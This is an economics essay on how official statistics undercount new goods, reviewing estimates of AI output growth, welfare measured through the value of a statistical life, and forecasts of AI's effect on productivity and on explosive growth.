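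The 0.4 points leave out free goods and what Reinsdorf and Schreyer call truly novel products, such as the first smartphones. They think the unmeasured gains from novel digital products are probably significant but would not change the overall index much, because people spend little on a product when it first appears. This argument is good for a third kind of Cheerios but much weaker for the antibiotic, which is worth far more than its small share of spending suggests.

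Their other reply is that gains of this kind do not belong in GDP, because GDP measures production and statisticians have no agreed way to estimate reservation prices. *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2017) gives an example of a consumer gaining without any increase in production. Someone who reads online reviews may choose a better restaurant and enjoy her $30 dinner more. The restaurants have produced no more than before, so GDP should not rise. Hulten and Nakamura propose leaving GDP as it is and publishing an "expanded GDP" beside it that adds what consumers would pay for such improvements.

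I think they are right about what GDP is for, although the line between production and welfare is less clear than it sounds. Many of the price indexes used to calculate real GDP in the United States come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which aims to measure the cost of living. Either way, their reply is about where to record the gain, not how large it is.

### A steady error and a growing one

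Much of the recent dispute is about whether the error has grown. Hulten and Nakamura note that US GDP per person grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2006 but only 1.5 percent from 2010 to 2015. Some economists suggested that growth had continued as before and that statisticians were missing more of it because much of the benefit now came from free or fast-improving digital products.

Even a large error in the statistics would not explain the slowdown unless the error grew. If the statistics missed one percentage point a year throughout, true growth fell from 3.3 percent to 2.5 percent, the same drop as in the official figures. To account for the whole slowdown, the error would have to be 0.8 points larger in the second period than in the first. Reinsdorf and Schreyer's worst case for the total error is about half that size. Their upper limit for one part of it, how much digital replacements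 could lower inflation, fell from 0.2 points with the spending patterns of 2005 to 0.1 points with those of 2015.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) tested whether unmeasured digital products explain the slowdown in growth. Summarizing the results in *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) report that the measurement error is real but too small to account for the slowdown, and that it does not match the pattern across countries. Growth did not slow most in the countries where digital products matter most, as it should have if they were the cause.

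Someone can therefore believe that statistics have always missed a lot and also that the slowdown was real. An error of one point a year that never changes cannot explain a slowdown, yet over a century it makes measured growth too small by a factor of 2.7. Estimates of the error also cover different goods and periods:

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Growth missed, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
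| Nordhaus's low and high cases | 1800–1992 | All consumption | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink | 1900–1990 | Consumer goods, without services | about 1.5 |
| Boskin Commission | From 1996 | US consumer prices, with about half the error from quality and new products | 1.1 |
| Cafarella and colleagues | 2007–2015 | Food | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Reinsdorf and Schreyer | Spending patterns of 2015 | Digital products and variety, without novel or free goods | at most about 0.4 |

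The high figures mostly come from long periods that include the arrival of electricity, cars and modern medicine. The lowest comes from a calculation that excludes entirely new goods. If advanced AI brings many such goods, the older periods may be a better guide, even though their data are worse.

### Measuring the output of AI

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada estimated in May 2026 that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. Theirs is the largest growth estimate in this debate.

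Korinek and McKelvey first calculate how many hours the chips in AI data centers ran, using estimates of how much power the centers use and which chips they contain. They then multiply those hours by the rental price of each type of chip to get spending on AI computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Few data exist on how companies divide this computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to developing models and half to running them for users.

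For the half that serves users, they built a price index from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for access to AI models. They grouped models by their scores on standard tests and followed the cheapest model in each group. For a given level of performance, the price of a given amount of text fell about 97 percent a year. Answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell less, about 94 percent. A dollar bought about 16 times as many answers as a year earlier. Spending grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2025, so output for users grew by a factor of about 38.5.

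For the half that develops models, they multiplied the 3.1-fold growth in computing by progress in algorithms, which cuts the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two thirds a year, to get a factor of 8.9. The average of 38.5 and 8.9 is 23.7, or growth of about 2,270 percent.

The often-quoted $250 billion is a different measure, called "AI GDP". It treats the AI industry as if it were a country that sells services to humans and imports electricity and labor from them. For 2025, it adds $110 billion for model development to an estimated $164 billion in revenue from AI services, then subtracts $23 billion for power and workers. The revenue estimate is the cost of the computing plus 50 percent. The total is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines, and after adjustment for quality it grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year.

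Both growth rates depend heavily on the price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD index of AI prices that fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58 percent a year, compared with Korinek and McKelvey's 94 percent. With the OECD's rate, output for users in 2025 would have grown by around 480 percent instead of more than 3,700 percent. The OECD index covers more than text models, so it is not a direct replacement, but the difference shows how uncertain the growth estimate is.

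Even with a perfect price index, this growth would not measure benefit. Suppose a user spends $20 a month on AI and the price of everything she does with it falls by 94 percent. She can now do the same things for $1.20, which leaves her $18.80 better off. If she keeps spending $20, she gets about 16 times as much, and the quality-adjusted statistics record $320 of output at the old prices. But she could have bought more at the old prices and chose not to, so the additional use is worth less than $300 to her, and perhaps very little. The blog Conversable Economist similarly notes that more speed and power may be valuable up to some level but add little beyond it.

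The same problem affects the national total. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion at 2023 prices, roughly the size of the US economy. The calculation values an enormous quantity at a price set when the product was scarce, as in Trammell's example of an ocean of orange juice. Korinek and McKelvey describe their figures as the growth of productive capacity, not as a benefit to people. They warn that good test scores may not translate into economic value and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

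The 2,000 percent figure also leaves out the gain from new abilities. When a model reaches a new level of performance, its group enters the price index a month later and affects only the price changes measured after that. Korinek and McKelvey do this to avoid distorting the index, but statistical offices use the same linking for dashboard cameras. The figure therefore probably exaggerates the value of getting more of what AI could already do, and it is still subject to new-goods bias for abilities AI did not have before.

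Little of this growth appears in GDP. Businesses use much of AI's output to make other things, and GDP counts it only through the final products. If all the measured improvement in quality had passed into those products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call these estimates upper bounds and do not claim that AI distorts the headline figures much today. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they ask statistical agencies to begin separate accounts for AI now, because such accounts take years to develop.

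They expect the error to matter more later. Computers and the internet mostly helped people do their work, so the gains could not grow much faster than the activities they supported. AI may replace the workers themselves. If it does, people will compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model, and its price may fall more slowly. Growth in capacity could then show up in GDP quite suddenly.

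## Measuring welfare by what people pay to avoid death

Estimates based on cereal sales, surveys about chatbots or the price of light value particular goods, so they leave out anything the economist did not think to include. Trammell and Jones propose a way to count every good at once. People who die lose everything they would have enjoyed, whether or not anyone has listed it, so the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death depends on how good they expect the rest of their lives to be.

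The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin 2013), a US Department of Transportation memorandum, gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so her VSL is $10 million. The figure applies only to small changes in risk, because few people could pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance of dying.

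### From a payment to a growth rate

Let W be the utility this woman expects from the rest of her life, on a scale where death is zero. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death costs her W/10,000. Let m be the utility she would get from one more dollar, so that paying $1,000 costs her 1,000 × m. If $1,000 is the most she would pay, the two costs are equal, and W/m is $10 million. In general,

VSL = W / m

A person's VSL can therefore rise because the rest of her life looks better or because an extra dollar matters less to her. The second reason partly explains why the rich pay more for safety than the poor.

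Nobody can observe m, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. As in Trammell's interest-rate equation, the interest rate, r, is the sum of people's impatience, or time preference, d, and the rate at which an extra dollar loses value to them. The value of an extra dollar must therefore be falling by r − d a year. Since W equals VSL times m, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth in W = growth in VSL + d − r

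Suppose the woman would pay $1,060 next year to avoid the same risk, 6 percent more than she would pay now. With an interest rate of 4.7 percent and a time preference rate of 1 percent, each dollar is worth 3.7 percent less to her by then. The utility she would give up has therefore risen by about 2.3 percent, and so has the utility she expects from the rest of her life.

The formula needs no price index. If all prices and incomes doubled overnight and nothing else changed, her VSL would double, each dollar would be worth half as much to her, and W would stay the same. Steady inflation adds equally to the growth of the VSL and to the interest rate, so it cancels out. Adjusting both for inflation with the same badly flawed index would still give the right answer, because the error would cancel too.

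New goods can enter the formula in two ways. A new antibiotic raises W by making the rest of life longer and better. A new kind of entertainment also gives people another use for their money, so extra dollars stay valuable and people are willing to save at a lower interest rate. The formula includes cleaner air, lower crime and greater political freedom too, even though people don't buy them.

### The American figures

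Trammell and Jones take their early data from Costa and Kahn's *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (2002). Costa and Kahn matched census records of full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 with the rate of fatal accidents in each man's industry. They then estimated how much more men in dangerous industries earned than men of similar age, education and background in safer ones.

In 1940, men aged 18 to 30 who had attended high school but not college earned about $1 more an hour, in 1990 dollars, in jobs with one more death per million hours worked. A million hours of the riskier work therefore paid an extra $1 million and involved one more death, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $1 million. By 1980 the premium for the same added risk was $5.35 an hour, which implies a VSL of about $5.3 million.

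Costa and Kahn had no comparable accident data after 1980. For 2024, Trammell and Jones use the official $13.7 million from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). For the interest rate they use the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a lower return on bills for their convenience. Slides that Trammell and Jones presented in March 2026 give these results, in percent a year:

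| Period | Growth in VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

For the whole period, 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year. (Some of the other rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) In nominal dollars, the VSL rose roughly 150-fold, while the value of an extra dollar fell to about 1/22 of its initial level. Lifetime utility therefore rose by a factor of about 150/22, or nearly seven.

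In a second version, Trammell and Jones replace the wage data with the assumption that the VSL grows in proportion to income. Lifetime utility then rises by a factor of 5.1. In the abstract of their June 2026 working paper, they report a rise of "more than a factor of five", which fits both versions. Lifetime utility only about doubles in the usual calculation, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth of about 2 percent a year.

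### Why the estimate is so high

The slides do not support the claim in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* that the gap exists because willingness to pay for survival has grown several times faster than consumption. After adjustment for official inflation, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 2.2 percent a year, about as fast as consumption.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) shows that the value of life can rise faster than consumption under standard preferences, so a VSL that outpaced consumption would not by itself be evidence of new goods. People who can already afford plenty of everything gain little from buying more, but another year of life lets them enjoy all of it for longer.

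Most of the gap comes from low interest rates. After inflation, the interest rate averaged 0.9 percent, slightly less than the assumed time preference of 1 percent. According to the formula, an extra inflation-adjusted dollar was therefore worth about as much in 2024 as in 1940, even though Americans were spending about five times as much. With logarithmic utility, a common choice in the usual calculation, the value of an extra dollar would have fallen by 2 percent a year. The same VSL data would then imply that lifetime utility grew by only 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over the whole period.

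New goods could explain why extra money stayed so useful, as Trammell argues. But in the version that ties the VSL to income, the result depends only on incomes, interest rates and the assumed time preference. That version contains no evidence about how people's willingness to pay for safety changed.

The gain is also very uneven. Lifetime utility rose by a factor of about 5.8 in the 1940s and 1960s combined, and by only about 1.2 in the other 64 years. Life probably did not improve that unevenly. In the 1940s, the interest rate was almost four points below inflation. Under the formula, a rate this low implies that people were very keen to save, but during the war the government rationed many goods and held down its own borrowing costs.

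The jump in the 1960s may be mostly noise. Costa and Kahn's estimates range from $1.1 million to $2.1 million for 1960 and from $2.8 million to $4.9 million for 1970, but the link between danger and pay was not statistically significant in any of their 1960 samples. They consider the overall upward trend they estimate a lower bound, partly because benefits other than wages made up more of workers' pay by 1980.

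### The fall since 1980

According to the same table, lifetime utility fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, when Americans gained the internet and the smartphone. Either life got worse despite these goods, or the method doesn't measure their value.

The data are too weak to tell. The 1980 figure comes from young and middle-aged men in a limited set of industries. The 2024 figure comes from nine later wage studies, with data from about 1997 to 2003, whose results Trottenberg and Rivkin averaged and applied to people of all ages. In an earlier post on the method, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that using the official figure to extend the analysis to the present might not teach us much, because VSL estimates vary so much by method.

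The FAA, the US aviation regulator, put the value of a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023, with a range of $7.9 million to $18.5 million. If the 2024 value is uncertain by the same proportion, lifetime utility could have fallen by as much as about 50 percent since 1980 or risen by as much as about 10 percent, which would still be a small gain for 44 years.

### The choice of interest rate

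A one-point error in the interest rate changes estimated growth by one point a year, which over 84 years changes the total by a factor of about 2.3. For the version that ties the VSL to income, the slides give:

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate + 1 point | 5.1 |
| Treasury bill rate + 2 points | 2.2 |
| Treasury bill rate + 3 points | 1.0 |
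| Treasury bill rate + 4 points | 0.4 |

If the rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the fivefold gain becomes a fall of more than half. A rate that high is plausible because someone with credit card debt can earn much more by paying it off than by buying Treasury bills, and stocks have returned several points more than bills on average, though at greater risk.

Trammell tested his earlier estimates with a hypothetical safe investment that doubled every decade, or about 7 percent a year. Even with no time preference, lifetime utility rose by 61 percent between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46 percent by the usual calculation. But the value of a statistical life grew by an average of only 6 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, less than the investment's return, so over that period the same test would show lifetime utility falling by more than half.

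Time preference matters just as much and is equally hard to estimate. If people cared as much about next year as about this year, the factor of nearly seven would drop to about three. With a 2 percent annual rate of time preference, it would be about 16.

Another assumption may make the estimates too low. Trammell and Jones assume savers can buy fair annuities, which pay a higher return to people who survive and nothing after death. Without annuities, the chance of dying gives people another reason to spend now instead of saving. If they save anyway, extra money must keep more of its value than the formula assumes. Dropping this assumption adds about one percentage point to annual growth and raises the two estimates to 17.3 and 12.8.

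### Saving for disasters

Interest rates reflect savers' expectations, which can be wrong. People who remembered the Great Depression may have accepted low returns on safe savings because they feared another one, when each dollar would matter more to them. If no depression came, each dollar's value to them fell faster than they had expected, and the formula overstates their gain. Trammell points out that such errors don't bias the estimate if savers are right on average, but the United States after 1940 may have been luckier than its savers had reason to expect.

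Large swings in the value of money can make the interest rate misleading even when expectations are right. Suppose that an extra dollar is equally likely to become 50 percent more valuable or 50 percent less valuable each year. The expected change is zero, but one good year and one bad year together leave the dollar worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was. Because the interest rate reflects the expected change, it may not show a decline that most people experience. Standard finance models can explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds only if these swings are very large. According to the March 2026 slides, allowing for such swings can make growth in lifetime utility negative, and Trammell and Jones were still working on the problem.

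### What else makes people avoid death

W is the utility people assign to life minus the utility they assign to death. Suppose a man in 1940 expected an afterlife half as good as his life on earth. If his grandson has the same quality of life but expects nothing after death, W is twice as large for the grandson, and the formula gives a doubling of welfare. In a passage that Faster, Please! quotes, Trammell and Jones note that people might also have become more eager to stay alive for the sake of others.

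*The Rising Premium of Life, Part 2*, a LessWrong essay, argues that higher incomes don't fully explain why people have become more cautious. According to the essay, rich children in 1970 had more freedom to roam than poor children have today, even though letting a child roam costs nothing. The essay gives a 35 percent probability to the theory that people have become more averse to all risks, including those in their careers and social lives. If that theory is right, some of the rise in the VSL may not come from better lives.

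Wage premiums also depend on how dangerous workers think their jobs are. If miners in 1940 underestimated the danger and miners in 1980 did not, the premium would have risen even if both groups valued their lives equally. Trammell takes the gap between his estimate and the usual one as slight evidence for each of five explanations: faster growth in well-being, slower growth in the VSL than the data show, a greater aversion to death itself, a change in how people judge risks, and savers who were repeatedly wrong about the future value of money. He thinks none of these is likely to explain the whole gap by itself.

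### Could the method detect AI's benefits?

Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI which GDP misses may show up as a higher VSL. The official VSL would not show them. The Department of Transportation set it at $9.1 million for 2012 and has since updated it with this formula, which the FAA reproduces:

new VSL = old VSL × (rise in prices) × (rise in real income)^e

The exponent e is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1 percent. Published estimates run from about 0.5 to more than 1.5, and the department uses 1. When e is 1, the price index cancels out and the official VSL follows median earnings in current dollars. The $14.2 million for 2025 therefore contains no evidence about how much people value life with smartphones or chatbots. If AI cured a disease without changing anyone's earnings, the official VSL would stay the same.

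New wage studies could detect such a change, but only if it were large. The estimates that Trottenberg and Rivkin averaged run from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars, although the underlying data are only a few years apart. A 10 percent improvement in people's lives would be hard to detect among differences that large. The studies also need workers in dangerous jobs, and there would be fewer such workers if robots took over mining and construction.

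A new good can even lower the VSL. In Trammell's model of the welfare ceiling, a buyer with $100 and ten goods has a utility of 9. Two new goods raise her utility by 17 percent, to 10.56, but they also give her new uses for money, so the value of an extra dollar rises from 0.01 to 0.0144. The value she places on a year of life is her utility divided by the value of an extra dollar, so it falls from $900 to $733. She would therefore pay 19 percent less for safety even though she is better off.

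The formula handles this correctly if savers expected the new goods. They need not know what the goods will be, only that money will be more useful once the goods arrive. They would then save more in advance, interest rates would fall, and the lower rates would offset the fall in the VSL. If the goods came as a complete surprise, interest rates would not have moved beforehand, and the formula would show a loss.

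Expectations about AI can also change the VSL before any new good arrives, because W includes the future people expect. People have more to lose by dying this year if they become convinced that AI will soon cure cancer, and less if they expect AI to make life worse. Because the formula covers everything that affects people's lives, it cannot separate AI's contribution from that of, say, a change in crime or the climate.

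Forecasters cannot use the formula to predict AI's benefits, because they would need to know how fast the VSL will grow. Long-term interest rates give some evidence of how useful investors expect money to be, but no market price shows what people will pay for safety in 2040. Forecasters could assume that the VSL will grow as fast as income, as the official formula does, but that assumption leaves out any new good that makes life more worth living without raising anyone's income. To include such goods, they would have to predict how much AI's new goods will improve people's lives, which is what they were trying to estimate with the formula.

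## What AI forecasts assume about goods not yet invented

Most economic forecasts about AI predict productivity or GDP, not well-being. These forecasts require an assumption about goods that don't exist yet, and the assumption is easy to miss because it is usually part of the formula.

### Cheaper versions of today's tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known cautious forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in 2024. He divided the economy into tasks and estimated how much AI would lower the cost of the ones people already do. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers he multiplied:

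20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

AI could help with tasks that account for 20 percent of GDP, and within ten years it would be profitable to use it for 23 percent of those. Businesses that used it would save 27 percent of their labor costs, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of such work. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years. GDP would rise by more because cheaper production also encourages firms to invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the increase at 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

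The method relies on Charles Hulten's theorem that when producing something gets slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saved times that product's share of spending. If customer service accounts for 1 percent of spending and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy becomes 0.2 percent more productive. A treatment for a currently untreatable disease accounts for 0 percent of spending, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however much patients would pay for it. A price index that uses only old quantities leaves out new goods for the same reason.

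Later forecasts use similar arithmetic with larger numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes three possible paths for the United States up to 2030, without indicating how likely each one is. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different sizes.

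| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those done with AI | Saving or gain per task | Labor's share | Rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
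| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |
| *Scaling Laws* | 19.9% | not included | 175.1% | 57% | 20% in 10 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, and their three figures mean that costs fall by 26, 36 and 55 percent. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more computers and other capital. By 2030, GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

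The 20 percent estimate in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* looks too high given its assumptions. The calculation doesn't account for whether using AI is profitable. It also uses a 175 percent productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving. A cost saving can't exceed 100 percent, and someone who gets 2.75 times as much done cuts the cost of the work by 64 percent. The formula gives about 7 percent with that figure, or about 11 percent if the productivity gain is measured in logarithms.

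The highest estimate in the table is about 30 times the lowest, but all the estimates measure how much more cheaply people could get what they already buy.

### New tasks that add no new goods

Korinek and colleagues allow for new kinds of work. In their modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over, and in the extreme scenario none appear. The new tasks employ displaced workers, but they replace old tasks within a fixed range and cost the same as the work people still do. Korinek and colleagues write that these tasks add "no separate variety or weak-link term to output". The model includes no new kinds of goods or services for people to buy.

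The model does not account for the value of the particular scientific discoveries AI might make. The researchers asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, and 39 percent expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030. When the researchers enter such an answer into the model, it only raises the share of today's knowledge work that AI can do, whether the discovery is a cure for dementia or a theorem with no practical use.

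AI can also speed up research in the model, but new ideas only make workers more productive at the model's range of tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The researchers say their estimates of AI's effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. They also leave out robotics and the value of AI that people use at home.

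Acemoglu's 2024 paper left out AI's effects on science too, because he didn't expect large ones within ten years. He thinks new tasks matter and wants companies to build AI that creates more of them. But in MIT's article, he asks where the new tasks from generative AI will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet." He also warned that some could be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Sales from such work would raise GDP even if the public were worse off, which may already be happening with TikTok's advertising revenue. So leaving out new tasks could make an estimate of AI's benefits too low or too high.

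### Robots that build robots

Growth models with full automation give much higher numbers. In an ordinary economy, machines need people to run them. If capital earns 40 percent of income, as Korinek and colleagues assume, a standard production function implies that doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent. If robots can do every job, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of everything, including robots.

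Trammell writes the resulting growth rate as

g = s × A

where A is the number of robots that one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else, and s is the share of robots' work that goes into building more of them. If a robot can build two a year and a quarter of the work goes into building robots, output grows by 50 percent a year without any new invention. Better designs would raise A, so growth itself would speed up until A reached its physical limit. That limit may be very high. Trammell points out that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and factories with long supply chains might do better than an animal that has to make each copy inside its own body.

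The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes two influential analyses based on what economists call an AK model, one by Tom Davidson and one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Both define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two or three years.

Robots also need land and minerals, which nobody can manufacture, so each additional robot adds less output once these run short. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that more robots also means more research, which can offset this decline. Suppose robots and other things we can build account for 68 percent of production. Doubling them then raises output by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.60. Doubling research raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, according to an estimate that already allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. Output therefore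 still doubles, since 1.60 × 1.25 = 2. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that returns to research would stay this high with vastly more researchers, and nobody can test that now.

All these models treat output as a single composite good. Robots can turn it into meals, houses or more robots, and people who have ten times as much of it are ten times as rich. This assumption is harmless if preferences are homothetic, meaning that people ten times as rich would buy ten times as much of everything. The Foundation for American Innovation gives an example in which they would not. A pizzeria invests its profits in making pizza more efficiently, and output soars until customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers. The ideas that made pizza cheap may not help with hamburgers, so growth in the new product starts slowly again.

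### Benefits that someone can describe

Another way to forecast AI's value is to list the goods it might bring. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI lets biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to prevent or cure Alzheimer's disease, most cancers and nearly all natural infectious diseases, and thinks it might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

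These are important new goods. A cure for Alzheimer's would be to a patient today roughly what antibiotics would have been to Nathan Rothschild, yet it adds nothing to a task-based estimate. Amodei may be too optimistic about what AI can do or how soon.

But Amodei's list can include only what he could describe in 2024, and most of its medical items are cures for already known harms. A doctor in 1836 could have wished for a cure for infections, but he would hardly have wished for Wikipedia, because the want it serves best, looking up almost anything within seconds, depends on technology he had never heard of. Adding up the value of everything on the list would therefore leave out any benefit that nobody has thought of, and we can't tell from the list how large those benefits might be.

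### Every good becomes free and GDP grows by 2 percent

Trammell models an endless supply of future goods without specifying what they are. In the model, output of every good eventually becomes unlimited, yet measured GDP grows at a constant rate forever.

A person who has x units of a good gets utility from it of

1 − e^(−x)

so no good can ever be worth more than 1 to her. Goods become free one after another, good n at time n. Until then, one unit costs n − t, the time left until it is free. The price falls slowly at first in percentage terms and then faster and faster.

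At any date, the consumer has all she could want of the goods that are already free. She spends her whole budget, which is the same every year, on goods that will become free within one unit of time. If a good will become free in time i, she buys −log i units of it. She buys no goods that are further from being free, because even the first small amount would cost more than it is worth to her.

The unit of time can be any length. If we make it 200 years, goods at different stages look like this:

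| Years until the good is free | Price of one unit | Units bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth in quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 10.9% |

In every row, the weight times the growth rate is 2 percent. Real GDP weights each good's growth by spending, so it also grows by 2 percent a year. The good in the last row is about to become unlimited, but people now spend so little on it that it hardly affects the average. By the time it is free, it has no weight, and spending has shifted to newer goods that are still scarce.

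New-goods bias can't explain this result. In the model, the statistical office records every price and quantity correctly, and each good enters at its reservation price, when people buy none of it, so there is no surplus at entry for the statistics to leave out.

GDP does not track well-being in the model either. A person gets 1 unit of utility from each free good and a constant total of ½ from the scarce ones, so utility rises by the same amount every century, while GDP grows more than fiftyfold every 200 years.

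### What the model assumes

The result depends on strong assumptions. The benefit people can get from each good must be limited, and there must always be another good to move on to. Each new good must be as valuable as the last and must start out expensive.

New goods must also keep arriving at a steady pace. If AI brought forward the date when each good becomes free, so that goods became free ten times as fast, measured growth would be 20 percent a year instead of 2. In this model, measured growth would be fastest if people ran out of new things to invent, because all their spending would go to the last few scarce goods, and measured GDP would explode as those became free too.

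Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth stopped driving it. He cites James Bessen's finding that several important types of goods took a rising share of GDP as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them. This finding fits the model but doesn't show that new goods kept growth steady.

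People could also want unlimited amounts of some goods. Someone who wants to explore other galaxies can always use more rockets. If such people owned many of the robots, they would not shift their spending to new goods as the model requires.

### How fast could measured growth become?

Trammell does not predict that growth will stay constant. If people automate everything, he thinks robots' ability to copy themselves is a powerful argument for explosive growth, and he calls a growth rate roughly one million to ten million times today's a natural central case. He is also persuaded by the argument that robots doing everything people do, but 100 times as fast, could get through the next thousand years of economic history in ten years. This argument assumes that research can be sped up that much and that the economy would otherwise have kept growing for a thousand years.

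But he also describes two ways measured growth could stay much lower. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that a good in fixed supply will hold GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Such goods could include natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, clear flight paths for private jets, or services that people want from a human being. If robots made everything else almost free, people might spend nearly all their money on these goods, whose supply could hardly grow. Banning beach rentals would then make GDP grow faster, though nobody would be better off.

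In the other two thirds of cases, he is extremely uncertain. The middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from 10 times today's rate to a trillion times, which leaves a one in four chance that it never reaches ten times. Together the two possibilities give

1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

so he puts even odds on growth never rising more than tenfold. World GDP has grown by roughly 3 percent a year, and ten times that is the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. A skeptic could read his forecast as a coin flip against explosive growth, and an enthusiast as a coin flip for it.

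These odds are judgments, not the output of a model. The 1 in 3 matters most, because without it the chance of staying below a tenfold rise would be only 1 in 4. I'm inclined to think goods in fixed supply deserve at least that much weight, because people already pay enormous sums for old paintings and well-located land.

Goods in fixed supply are an extreme case of what economists call weak links, inputs that hold back output because other inputs can't easily replace them. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost and all workers moved to the other half, output would rise only fourfold, because the remaining tasks would limit it. But weak links may only delay explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which growth becomes infinite despite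 them, as long as automation advances fast enough.

### The case for slow diffusion

Acemoglu expects even AI's current abilities to spread slowly. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 republished as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to completely take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He notes that electricity took decades to change how factories worked because organizations had to change too. He also cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost no benefit for the next twenty years because of a corporate takeover, a mismatch with the market and compatibility problems.

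In October 2026, he acknowledged in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected when he made his forecast, but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them in production. Data on use support him so far. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and Anton Korinek and colleagues assume that by mid-2026 it did only 10 percent of the work it could affect. Korinek points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even very capable AI will not affect the economy unless people use it.

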